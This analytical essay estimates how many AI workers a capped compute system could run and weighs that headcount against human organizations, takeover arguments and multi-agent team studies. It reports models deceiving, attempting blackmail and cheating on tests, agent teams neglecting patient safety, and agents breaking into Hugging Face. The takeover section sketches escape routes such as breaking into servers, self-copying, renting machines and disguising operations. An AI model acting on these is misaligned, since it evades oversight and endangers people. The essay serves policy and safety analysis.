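Davidson then assumed that each new GPT generation would have ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training data. Training compute would grow a hundredfold and compute per token tenfold, so the number of copies would rise to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. Under a fixed cap, the number would instead fall from 10 million copies of GPT-4 to 1 million of GPT-5 and 100,000 of GPT-6. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, this growth in model size didn't happen with GPT-5. Davidson's assumption implies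 that GPT-5 has 5 trillion parameters, which is 17 to 100 times Epoch AI's estimate of its active parameters.

*Counting AGIs* makes several estimates of its own and concludes that the first AGIs would probably number between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions. The table restates the estimates from its four main methods. The ranges come from the human speeds it assumes, 1.16 to 13.33 tokens per second, which the brain method doesn't use.

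| Method | FLOP/s per AGI | AGIs at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per token stays constant | 3×10^11 to 3.6×10^12 | 28 to 320 million |
| Chip throughput for a 2030 model | 4.5×10^14 to 5.2×10^15 | 19,000 to 220,000 |
| Human brain | 10^15 | 100,000 |
| Compute per token grows in proportion to training compute | 2.6×10^17 to 3×10^18 | 34 to 390 |

The most generous method starts from ChatGPT's traffic, which the post estimates at 9 million tokens per second, and assumes that future models will need no more computation per token. It divides the speed of GPT-4's training cluster by this traffic to get 270 billion FLOP per token, about half the leaked figure for GPT-4. However, OpenAI may have served users on a different amount of hardware.

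The chip method starts with an estimate that one H100 can produce 256 tokens per second with GPT-4, then divides that rate by 100 because a 2030 model might have 100 times as many parameters. For a model of GPT-4's size, the cap would allow 1.9 to 22 million thinkers.

The method that gives the lowest headcount uses GPT-3's ratio of training compute to compute per token. For a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP, this implies a model with more than 100,000 trillion parameters. The post calls this its least appealing approach, and nothing in recent model development supports it.

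The post also adjusts for AIs that need 10 to 100,000 times as many tokens as a person to do the same work. Its formula puts this adjustment in the wrong place, which would give less capable AIs a higher headcount, but its table reduces the headcount correctly. The post then suggests multiplying by three because AIs don't sleep, by four to account for several AGI projects, and by two if developers stop training. Only the factor of three makes sense for a single capped system.

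The post estimates available compute from the size of training runs, and its estimate turned out to be too low. It projected 2.8×10^19 FLOP/s for an AGI developer in 2025, but OpenAI's inference fleet alone performed about four times that by that autumn.

### Estimates from 2026

Newer estimates count agents instead of human-speed thinkers. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many GPUs chipmakers could build with the high-bandwidth memory shipped from 2025 through 2027, then multiplies by the number of agents each GPU can run. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model like those behind today's coding tools. The result is 33 to 171 million agents using leading models, or about 1.9 billion using DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

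Li and Bye calculate their headcount from chip memory, so restating it for 10^20 FLOP/s requires an estimate of the chips' speed. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Growth of 3.3 times a year would add about 210 million over the three years. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, the three-year total would be about 140 million. At 16 bits, these fleets would be 1,350 to 2,100 times as fast as the cap allows, so the cap would allow roughly 16,000 to 130,000 agents running leading models, or 0.9 to 1.4 million running DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

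Li and Bye count agents that run nonstop as working the same hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Each agent counts as 4.2 employees because a full week is 4.2 times as long as a 40-hour work week. On the same basis, the cap would allow leading-model agents to work as many hours as about 67,000 to 530,000 employees.

01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that global compute could support 6.8 million digital employees in early 2026. It assumes that each one writes 100 tokens per second for 160 hours a month, that caching makes input processing negligible, and that cloud services use half their capacity. If that estimate covers the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents then in operation, a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would allow about 43,000.

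The figure of 6.8 million employees looks low, because together they would write about 13 trillion tokens a day, less than the 19 trillion that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI alone in 2025. Both figures could be right if most of OpenAI's tokens came from much smaller models than these employees use. The headcount also depends on the speed of 100 tokens per second. At 10 tokens per second, the same output would support ten times as many thinkers.

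Any fixed conversion from FLOP/s to agents will also become outdated as hardware changes. Jason Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times over the year, while 8-bit computing speed grew only 2.6 times. Averaged across new and old hardware, each FLOP/s could therefore support about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. The index behind this result, introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s.

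### Why the estimates differ

The full comparison includes the two main brain-based figures from Carlsmith. "Performed" means the cap counts operations performed, and "nominal" means it counts the chips' rated 16-bit speed.

| Estimate | Date | FLOP/s per worker | Headcount at 10^20 FLOP/s | Counting convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, central figure | 2020 | 10^15 | 100,000 | Minds at any moment; performed |
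| Carlsmith, synapses and spikes | 2020 | 10^13 to 10^17 | 1,000 to 10 million | Minds at any moment; performed |
| Davidson, future AGI | 2023 | 10^16 | 10,000 | AGIs at any moment; performed |
| Davidson, GPT-4 | about 2023 | 10^13 | 10 million | Thinkers at any moment; performed |
| *Situational Awareness* | 2024 | 5.6×10^13 | 1.8 million | Thinkers at any moment; nominal |
| *Counting AGIs*, constant compute per token | late 2024 | 3×10^11 to 3.6×10^12 | 28 to 320 million | Thinkers at any moment; performed |
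| *Counting AGIs*, chip throughput | late 2024 | 4.5×10^14 to 5.2×10^15 | 19,000 to 220,000 | Thinkers at any moment; nominal |
| *Counting AGIs*, proportional growth | late 2024 | 2.6×10^17 to 3×10^18 | 34 to 390 | Thinkers at any moment; performed |
| Dean, early 2027, by hardware | April 2025 | 6.7×10^13 | 1.5 million | Thinkers at any moment; nominal |
| Dean, early 2027, by operations | April 2025 | 2.3×10^14 | 430,000 | Thinkers at any moment; performed |
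| Milkweed | about 2025 | 5×10^14 | 200,000 | Workers at any moment; nominal |
| Epoch AI, operations performed | 2025 | 1.7×10^13 | 6 million | Eight-hour workers; performed |
| Epoch AI, nominal speed | 2025 | 6.8×10^13 | 1.5 million | Eight-hour workers; nominal |
| 01.me | March 2026 | 2.4×10^15 | 43,000 | Employees working 160 hours a month; nominal |
| Li and Bye, leading models | October 2026 | 8×10^14 to 6×10^15 | 16,000 to 130,000 | Agents at any moment; nominal |
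| Li and Bye, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | October 2026 | 7×10^13 to 1.1×10^14 | 0.9 to 1.4 million | Agents at any moment; nominal |

Differences in compute per token cause the most disagreement among the counts. Davidson's count for GPT-4 is 23 times Dean's count by operations for early 2027, and a twentyfold difference in compute per token explains nearly all of that gap. Model choice has a similar effect in Li and Bye's estimate, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro supports 11 to 58 times as many agents as the leading models.

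The definition of a worker matters almost as much. Human thinking rates in these estimates differ by a factor of 11, and Epoch AI's switch from defining workers by thinking speed to defining them mostly by finished work changes the count by another factor of 11. Differences in working hours and in the choice between performed and nominal speed are easier to correct. For Epoch AI's figures, these corrections are factors of three and about four, respectively.

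Some estimates agree only because differences in their assumptions cancel out. Davidson's 10 million and Epoch AI's 6 million are close even though Epoch AI assumes nine times as many tokens per workday. Two of Epoch AI's other assumptions offset most of that difference. It counts eight-hour workdays, which triples the result, and it assumes about half as much compute per token.

Milkweed and Epoch AI have better reasons to agree, because both estimate finished work from METR's tasks. At nominal speed and with eight-hour workdays, Milkweed's count is 600,000 and Epoch AI's is 1.5 million. METR's tasks are mostly software work that models could already complete in 2025, so the two results don't provide independent evidence about other jobs.

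## Human organizations as a measure of dangerous scale

Most of the estimates so far put the number of AI workers that a 10^20 FLOP/s system could run between 1,000 and 50 million. Human organizations of that size have built the first atomic bombs, landed people on the Moon and read an enemy's secret messages in wartime. Their sizes give a rough idea of what the cap might permit, at least for the part of the work that AI can do.

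### Large organizations

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs in about three years, had around 129,000 workers at its peak in June 1944. Roughly 84,500 of them worked in construction and 40,500 ran the plants that made uranium and plutonium. The Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, had only a few thousand staff, including technicians and clerks. The laboratory accounted for about 4 percent of the project's cost, and the plants for more than 80 percent.

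Apollo employed about 400,000 people at its peak in the mid-1960s, roughly nine in ten of them at contractors and universities. The workforce included welders, machinists and the seamstresses who sewed the spacesuits. If a quarter were scientists and engineers, which is only a guess, Apollo had about 100,000 of them at its peak. It reached the Moon in July 1969, a little over eight years after President Kennedy set the goal.

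Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking center, had about 9,000 staff in early 1945. Most ran machines, typed, translated or kept card indexes. The section that used the Colossus computers against the German army's Lorenz cipher had around 50 codebreakers and engineers, plus more than 270 navy women who operated the equipment. Harry Hinsley, a historian who had worked at Bletchley, estimated that intelligence from decoded messages shortened the war by two to four years.

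Signals intelligence now employs many more people. US budget documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 listed about 35,000 employees in the program that covers the National Security Agency and the armed forces' codebreaking units. The agency is reputed to be the country's largest employer of mathematicians, but it doesn't publish the number.

The staff of the leading AI companies is the most relevant benchmark for the risk that AI speeds up its own development. Epoch AI estimates that these companies employ around 10,000 people, not all of them researchers. That is a small workforce for the amount of money involved. *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024) cites a forecast of more than $1 trillion in spending on data centers over the next few years. In current dollars, Apollo cost about $300 billion and the Manhattan Project about $20 billion.

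### Small groups

Some of the discoveries behind these large projects came from a handful of people. Three Polish mathematicians were reading messages from Germany's Enigma machine by 1933, years before Bletchley opened. In 1940, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated that a bomb would need only about a kilogram of uranium-235. Their figure was much too low, but they were right that an aircraft could carry such a bomb, and their memorandum helped persuade Britain to start a bomb program. Eight people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

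Small groups have also done great harm. Nineteen hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people on September 11, 2001. The FBI concluded that a single microbiologist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people later that year. By contrast, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of followers and a great deal of money, yet its attempts to spread anthrax failed. Its chemists did make sarin, a nerve agent that members released on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

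### Which benchmarks the cap passes

Dividing 10^20 FLOP/s by the size of an organization gives the most compute each AI worker could use if the cap is to allow as many workers as the organization has people. For Apollo, this is 2.5×10^14 FLOP/s. The table compares each benchmark with five of the earlier headcounts:

- 1,000, from the high end of Carlsmith's count of synapses and spikes
- 100,000, from Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain
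- 1 million, from Byrnes's upper bound for the brain
- 6 million, from Epoch AI's estimate of digital workers
- 50 million, from the example model thinking at 10 tokens per second

| Benchmark | Total people | Scientists and engineers | Most FLOP/s per worker | Lowest headcount that exceeds the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish Enigma team | 3 | 3 | 3×10^19 | 1,000 |
| Colossus section at Bletchley | about 330 | about 50 | 3×10^17 | 1,000 |
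| Bletchley Park | 9,000 | a small minority | 1.1×10^16 | 100,000 |
| Frontier AI companies | 10,000 | fewer than 10,000 | 10^16 | 100,000 |
| US signals intelligence | 35,000 | not public | 2.9×10^15 | 100,000 |
| Manhattan Project | 129,000 | a few thousand staff at Los Alamos | 7.8×10^14 | 1 million |
| Apollo | 400,000 | perhaps 100,000 | 2.5×10^14 | 1 million |
| World's largest employer | 2.1 million | – | 4.8×10^13 | 6 million |
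| World's researchers | 9 million | 9 million | 1.1×10^13 | 50 million |

All five estimates of how many AI workers the cap allows exceed the size of the small teams. Four exceed the headcount of Bletchley, the AI companies or US signals intelligence, and three exceed that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Only the highest exceeds the world's roughly 9 million full-time-equivalent researchers, a UNESCO figure for 2018.

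Running around the clock, the 100,000 minds in Carlsmith's central estimate equal 300,000 people working eight-hour days. This adjustment raises the estimate above the Manhattan Project's workforce, but not above Apollo's. Epoch AI's figure of 6 million already includes it.

For AI research, it is less clear that the cap allows more workers than the companies' 10,000 staff. The estimate based on OpenAI's survey was about 36,000 research workers at the cap, 3.6 times the companies' staff. But if each agent needs four H100 servers for experiments, as in METR's test, the cap allows only about 3,100.

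A headcount also doesn't show how quickly a project would finish. If Apollo averaged 300,000 people over eight years, it took 2.4 million person-years of work. Six million AI workers could do that much work in about five months, but nobody would have reached the Moon that fast. Engineers had to run some 2,000 full-scale tests to stop the main engine from burning unstably, and more thinkers would not have made each test much shorter.

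### Arguments that large numbers are dangerous

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described collective superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Collective superintelligence*, a reference entry based on the book, defines it as a large number of smaller intellects whose overall performance "vastly outstrips" that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains.

This standard is demanding because today's cognitive systems include companies, governments and the scientific community. A hundred thousand AIs that worked about as well as people would be comparable to one more large company. Fifty million could more plausibly meet the standard, since they would outnumber the world's researchers by more than five to one. They would still need to perform far better than existing institutions in many fields. Bostrom expects such groups to do best on problems whose parts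 members can work on at the same time.

Aguirre argues that many expert-level AIs running together would probably amount to a superintelligence. His argument depends partly on how well they could share what they know. He cites AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's point that copies of a neural network can exchange parameter updates directly, so what one copy learns can pass to the rest without teaching. Aguirre doesn't say how many AIs would be needed to amount to a superintelligence.

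He also stresses speed. A chief executive can follow the main decisions in a large company, but probably couldn't if everyone else worked 100 times faster. At the example model's compute per token, the cap would allow 500,000 workers at that speed. Their boss would have trouble supervising them even if each one were no better than a good employee.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues more directly from population in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could overpower humanity if there were enough of them and they coordinated against people. He assumes for the sake of argument that they would want to, and considers only whether they could.

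Karnofsky estimates how many AIs a developer could run on the hardware used for training. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP/s. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky notes that this is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

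Using 10^30 FLOP in a year takes an average of 3.2×10^22 FLOP/s, which is 317 times the cap. On Karnofsky's figures, one system at the cap could run 1 million copies, or one for every 5,000 people of working age. Even 50 million copies would equal only 1 percent of that population. A single system within the cap could therefore run far fewer copies than there are in Karnofsky's argument, but a few hundred such systems acting together could match that number.

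The starting population matters less if AIs can increase it. Karnofsky expects them to earn money and rent more computers, and to do research that allows more copies to run on the same hardware. If regulators could enforce the cap, it would stop a connected group from growing by adding computers, but the group could still grow by using its existing computers more efficiently.

Karnofsky also considers what could happen if people deliberately ran few human-level AIs. Most of the world's computers would then be available for an AI to take over, which the researcher Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI might break into enough servers to copy itself a few times, recruit human helpers and rent more machines. From outside, the operation could look like an ordinary trading business. The cap would help only if regulators could also detect AI running on undeclared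 machines.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei puts more weight on the quality of the workers. His "country of geniuses in a datacenter" consists of millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. Each copy works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed and can do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing experiments and working alone for weeks.

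Amodei asks what a national security adviser would worry about if a country of 50 million such people appeared around 2027. The country might be hostile, terrorists might use it, or a dictator or company that controlled it might seize power. Even a peaceful one could cause mass unemployment or destabilize the world by changing it too quickly. Amodei thinks the country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to.

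His figure of 50 million geniuses matches the top of the range for the cap, but they also act ten times as fast as other countries. Taken literally, that speed makes them equivalent to 500 million human-speed thinkers. At the example model's compute per token, the cap would allow 5 million geniuses at that speed, and fewer if a genius-level model needed more computation.

Some critics think this scenario is too modest. The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that Amodei implicitly assumes progress mostly stops once AI reaches this level. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, also titled *On the Adolescence of Technology*, one commenter argues that the geniuses would immediately start building better AI. Another replies that they would recognize the danger of creating minds much smarter than themselves and would wait until they knew how to control them. If the first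 commenter is right, the country's initial headcount would soon be a poor measure of what it could do.

### Why headcount is a poor measure of danger

Many large organizations don't threaten everyone else. The world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff, about twice the number of AI workers the cap would allow on Karnofsky's figures. Aguirre acknowledges that the world is full of very smart people with their own goals, and that "they are more-or-less manageable".

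Employees limit what their organizations can do because they can quit, refuse orders or tell outsiders. The Manhattan Project kept most of its workers from knowing what they were making, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. AI workers might provide fewer of these checks. Amodei describes a country of AIs that simply follows instructions as a country of mercenaries. A few thousand obedient experts could be more dangerous than a much larger workforce whose members might object.

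Rival organizations and the law also restrain large companies, though not completely. Aguirre points out that corporations seek political power to weaken regulation and sometimes undermine scientific research that shows their products are harmful. Karnofsky doubts that competition among AI developers would provide the same protection. If AIs at different companies sided with one another against people, the danger would depend on the AIs' combined strength.

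That is a big condition. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* objects that many of Karnofsky's scenarios seem to require a central strategist with an up-to-date picture of the world. It asks what abilities an AI would need to maintain a picture as good as the US military's, and what warning signs would appear as it gained those abilities. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* adds that a scenario in which hundreds of millions of AIs turn on their employer is too tidy, because it seems to leave out geopolitics and the messiness of real events.

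The danger also depends on the AIs' motives, which a count of workers doesn't measure. Amodei calls the likelihood that AIs would choose to take over "the key question". He thinks models acquire a range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from, and that some of the resulting behavior could be persistent and destructive. He rejects the view that training will inevitably make them seek power. He also rejects the view that it will reliably make them obedient, because models have already deceived people, attempted blackmail and cheated on tests.

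A lack of physical means would also limit AI workers. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers were building or running plants, so 129,000 AI thinkers could not replace them. The AIs would far outnumber the scientists at Los Alamos but would have no uranium to work with. Karnofsky replies that AIs could pay, deceive or threaten people into doing physical work for them, and Amodei adds that they could take over existing robots or design new ones. These methods could plausibly get small jobs done, but a uranium enrichment plant takes years to build and is hard to hide.

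Computer attacks need much less equipment, so the number of workers is a better guide for them, although access still matters more. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face numbered about 1,200, near the bottom of the range for the cap. Companies with access to many people can also have influence out of proportion to their staff. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's warning that AI companies could use their products to "brainwash" their users, who in some cases number in the tens or hundreds of millions.

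Headcount is least useful as a measure of danger when an attacker lacks only a small amount of expertise. Aguirre notes that someone with enough money could already afford to hire chemists to make a weapon, but would struggle to find any willing to do it. Aum Shinrikyo solved this problem by recruiting chemists who believed in its cause. A capable AI that followed instructions to make a weapon would remove the need to recruit anyone.

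Amodei worries most about biology, according to Axios, because attacks could be very destructive and are hard to defend against. He sees a serious risk that, across millions of people and several years, there will be a major attack that could kill millions, though he doesn't expect one as soon as AI makes such attacks widely possible. Each attacker might need only one AI adviser, and a single conversation with GPT-5 used less than a millionth of the cap.

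## Whether many AI workers add up to an organization

Comparing 6 million AI workers with Apollo's 400,000 people assumes that the AIs would combine their efforts as well as people do. Experiments with teams of AI agents in 2026 suggest that how well they do so depends on the work. Teams did far more than you would expect from their size when a computer could check each piece of the work, but much worse when the pieces depended on one another or the group had to pool its judgment.

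### Diminishing returns to parallel work

Ten people working on one research problem rarely make ten times as much progress as one person, partly because they try some of the same ideas. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect and describe it with an exponent, λ (lambda):

**Output = N^λ**

N is the number of workers, and output is a multiple of what one worker would produce in the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the workers doubles the output. If λ is 0.5, a million workers produce only 1,000 times as much as one.

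Estimates of λ vary widely. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues assumed a λ of 1 for their main results and 0.75 as a check. Studies that compare companies' research spending with their patents tend to find lower values, and Samuel Kortum cited a range of 0.1 to 0.6 in 1993. But patents are a crude measure of output, and a low λ is hard to distinguish from ideas becoming harder to find as a field matures.

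| AI workers on one problem | Output at λ = 0.25 | Output at λ = 0.5 | Output at λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 32 | 180 |
| 36,000 | 14 | 190 | 2,600 |
| 1 million | 32 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| 50 million | 84 | 7,100 | 595,000 |

Adding human researchers also brings diminishing returns, so a fair comparison applies the exponent to both groups. A million AI researchers would outnumber the roughly 10,000 staff of the frontier AI companies by 100 to 1. At λ = 0.5, they would make progress 10 times as fast as those staff. A low λ makes uncertainty about headcount matter less. The highest count in the table is 50,000 times the lowest, but at λ = 0.5 its output is only about 220 times as large.

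Diminishing returns also favor speed over numbers. A copy that runs ten times as fast can do ten times as much each day without duplicating anyone's work, so a group's rate of progress is its speed multiplied by N^λ. In Dean's example of hardware at 10^20 FLOP/s, running 1,000 fast copies instead of 440,000 slow ones cuts total token output by 93 percent. At λ = 0.5, the fast copies would still make about 40 percent more progress, provided they didn't have to wait for experiments.

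### Two very large proofs

In August 2026, Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng set dozens of Claude agents to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting its proof so that a computer can check every step. According to Anthropic, people had expected this to take years. The agents finished in 11 days, after writing about 6 billion output tokens and 13 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. Peng gave only occasional high-level instructions, such as which theorem to finish next.

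Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a repeat run with 1,000 agents. One agent led and the other 999 helped, with no researcher directing them. They finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the earlier run, and produced a proof a seventh as long.

If "dozens" means 50, then 20 times as many agents finished about 9 times as fast, which implies a λ of 0.74. But the larger team had a better model, a list of 59 intermediate milestones and 47 lemmas (smaller results) that the first team had already proved. A rough correction assumes that the second job needed as many tokens as the first. At the same writing speed, it would have taken 86 hours, and λ would be 0.37. This may overcorrect, since good teamwork could also have saved tokens. If the first team had between 24 and 100 agents, the two methods give values of λ from 0.3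 to 0.96, a range too wide to support a firm conclusion.

Each agent in the larger team also wrote an average of only 19 tokens per second, compared with about 126 in the first run if that run had 50 agents. The agents in the larger team may have spent much of their time waiting for assignments, for other agents' results or for Lean to check their code.

The runs were cheap by the standards of large organizations. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, so the second run's output would have cost about $80,000. Neither account gives the number of input tokens, but if the mix of input and output tokens resembled that of SemiAnalysis' coding sessions, the full cost would be around $1 million.

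The second run also used little of the computation the cap allows. The earlier analyst example used about 2×10^13 FLOP per token written, including the reading. At that rate, the 1,000 agents averaged 4×10^17 FLOP/s, so a system at 10^20 FLOP/s could run about 250 such teams at once.

An even larger formalization followed in October. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, a result about the building blocks of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is roughly 15,000 pages long. The agents' version has 43.1 million lines of Lean, and the work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. Axiom's announcement gives no token count or cost. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin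 and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors. If all of them worked full time for all 24 days, they put in about two person-years.

No one had tried to formalize the whole classification by hand. In the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2024), one participant thought it would be "hopeless trying to get humans to do it" and suggested it as a challenge for AI.

The best human benchmark is an earlier formalization of the Feit–Thompson theorem, one part of the classification. It took 15 people six years, as Han (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (in Chinese). That is at most 90 person-years, since some of them may have worked part time. The original Feit–Thompson proof fills 255 pages, so at the same rate per page, the whole classification would take up to 5,300 person-years. The next table uses these figures and assumes that formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem would also have taken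 90 person-years. "Agent-days" are the number of agents multiplied by the length of the run in days.

| Project | Agents | Time | Output tokens | Agent-days | Assumed human effort | Person-years per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, first run | about 50 | 11 days | 6 billion | 550 | 90 person-years | 1.8 |
| Fermat, second run | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | 2 billion | 1,200 | 90 person-years | 0.09 |
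| Finite simple groups | about 50 | 24 days | not public | 1,200 | 5,300 person-years | 106 |

On these assumptions, each agent in the second Fermat run did as much per day as 27 people. Even if the true human effort were a tenth of what is assumed, each agent would have done the work of almost three people. The figure for the finite simple groups is much less reliable, because people would have become faster as they built up a library of results.

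Token counts give a similar answer for Fermat. A person thinking at 10 tokens per second would need about 90 working years to get through 6 billion tokens. The close match with the assumed human effort is partly luck, but it suggests counting human-speed thinkers is at least reasonable for this kind of work.

### Why formal proofs divide so well

Formal mathematics is unusually easy to divide among agents because, once the team has written an exact statement of a theorem, one agent can work on the proof while others build on the statement. If the proof succeeds, their work fits together without further discussion.

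The first Fermat team worked this way through Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's DAPLab helped to build. The lab describes it as a tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs (DAPLab, 2026). The agents used this tree to find pieces ready to work on. Their earlier attempts without it had failed because they lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The 1,000-agent team managed without Prove2Me, but it had a shared database for claiming tasks and leaving notes.

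Lean also removes most of the need for trust. In an ordinary project, someone has to review each contribution, and a mistake can spread to everything built on it. Lean rejects an invalid proof immediately, no matter which agent wrote it. People still have to check that the statements mean what they are supposed to.

Even so, the gain from parallel work can be modest. Han describes FormaTheoria, which a team led by Tsinghua University researchers used to formalize four theorems from the classification, including Feit–Thompson. Running independent tasks in parallel made the system only 4.2 times as fast. Its proof network had 30,298 statements and definitions, and its longest chain of dependencies was 458 steps. If every item took equally long and had to wait for the items it depended on, even perfect coordination could make the work at most 66 times as fast. Agents can beat this limit by building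 on statements that others have yet to prove, but only after someone has worked out what those statements should be.

In these projects, people had largely done that already. Mathematicians had published the proofs, and the agents mostly had to fill in and check the details. A team looking for a new proof has no such plan and may discover after months that its main idea doesn't work.

### Controlled tests of team size

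The best evidence that agents can gain from working together is in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026). They gave identical copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Some copies worked alone, while others shared their findings through a common folder. Teams of five solved 8 percent of the games on average, while the best of five independent copies solved 2.2 percent. Matching a team of five took 33 independent copies, and matching a team of three took 13. In one game, a single copy failed all 64 attempts, but teams of five succeeded 65 percent of the time.

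Compared with independent attempts, this amounts to increasing returns, because one agent's discovery could save all the others from searching for it. But the teams solved only four of the 25 games even once, so a few large successes account for most of the gain. Independent copies did better when each had written fewer than about 400,000 tokens, because the teams had to spend some of their effort on coordination. Communication also didn't help on a set of computer tasks where agents couldn't reliably tell whether a partial solution was an improvement.

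In other tests, adding agents soon stopped helping. In *MECoBench* (2026), AI agents acting in simulated environments shared a fixed number of steps, and performance rose and then fell as teams grew from one to five. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern, and the number of tokens grew roughly with the square of the team's size. On logic problems, accuracy fell sharply between one agent and eight. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 setups and found that the number of agents had no clear effect. With a fixed computing budget, each agent had too little left for reasoning once there were more than three or four.

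Those budgets were tiny compared with 10^20 FLOP/s. An operator at the cap could give each of a thousand agents as much computation as the agent could use, so the tests don't imply that teams of four are the limit. The tests do suggest that splitting a short problem among many agents is wasteful.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested larger teams, with up to 32 agents building web applications. They concluded that teams of about eight were the most efficient because they used the fewest tokens per agent. This measure is misleading because total token use kept rising as teams grew, so a single agent used the fewest tokens to build each application. The scaling test also didn't measure whether larger teams built better applications.

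The paper's title refers to *The Mythical Man-Month*, a 1975 book by the software engineer Fred Brooks, who argued that adding people to a late project makes it later. One reason is that a group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk. Eight workers have 28 pairs, a thousand have about 500,000, and a million have about 500 billion. A hierarchy avoids most of these conversations. The lead in the second Fermat run needed only 999 links to its helpers, but no single lead could direct a million agents this way.

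### How teams of agents fail

Teams may also neglect things that a single agent would take care of. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between them. Sometimes one agent did the whole job, and sometimes a manager agent divided it among eight coders.

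The teams put much less weight on safety. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, keeping misinformation out of news recommendations, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Testing a team on one task therefore isn't enough to predict how a team of the same model will behave on another.

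The main explanation for the sepsis result was diffusion of responsibility. Each coder concentrated on its own part, so teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, notice that it would harm patients, and fix it. Differences in these three behaviors statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis task, but they explained the recommendation results less well. Group chats and peer review didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to write a safety specification and put one agent in charge of safety, with the power to change any file.

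These teams didn't necessarily get less done, since failing to catch sepsis cases saved money. A large group of AIs could likewise be productive but less careful than any of its members would be alone. That would make the group more dangerous than you'd expect from its size, even if nobody intended harm.

Agents can also fail to act at all. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave each of several users an agent and made the agents share a limited resource. In one setting, the agents had to divide an overnight computing budget among jobs of different importance. Teams of Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, compared with 64 percent when a single agent served everyone. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent to 10 percent, so the teams of 16 had fewer active members on average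 than the teams of 4.

Better instructions fixed some of these problems. In a simulated clinic, teams of Opus 5 handled 70.5 percent of urgent appointments successfully. Telling every agent to book patients the same day and act on what it heard from other callers raised the rate to 95.3 percent, above the 84.3 percent achieved by a single agent. The agents in *Worse Together* served people with competing wishes, so the results apply less directly to a workforce with one employer. But they show that a team with enough members and information can still fail because nobody has told the members what to prioritize.

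Building one complicated product is harder still. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of 10 to 80 agents that spent 12 hours making a fantasy game. With older models, the share of proposed code changes that made it into the game fell steeply as groups grew, often because the changes conflicted. Most newer models avoided conflicts by rarely working on the same files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files and still got most of its changes accepted. All the games were bad, whether the agents organized themselves, had assigned roles or answered to a "CEO".

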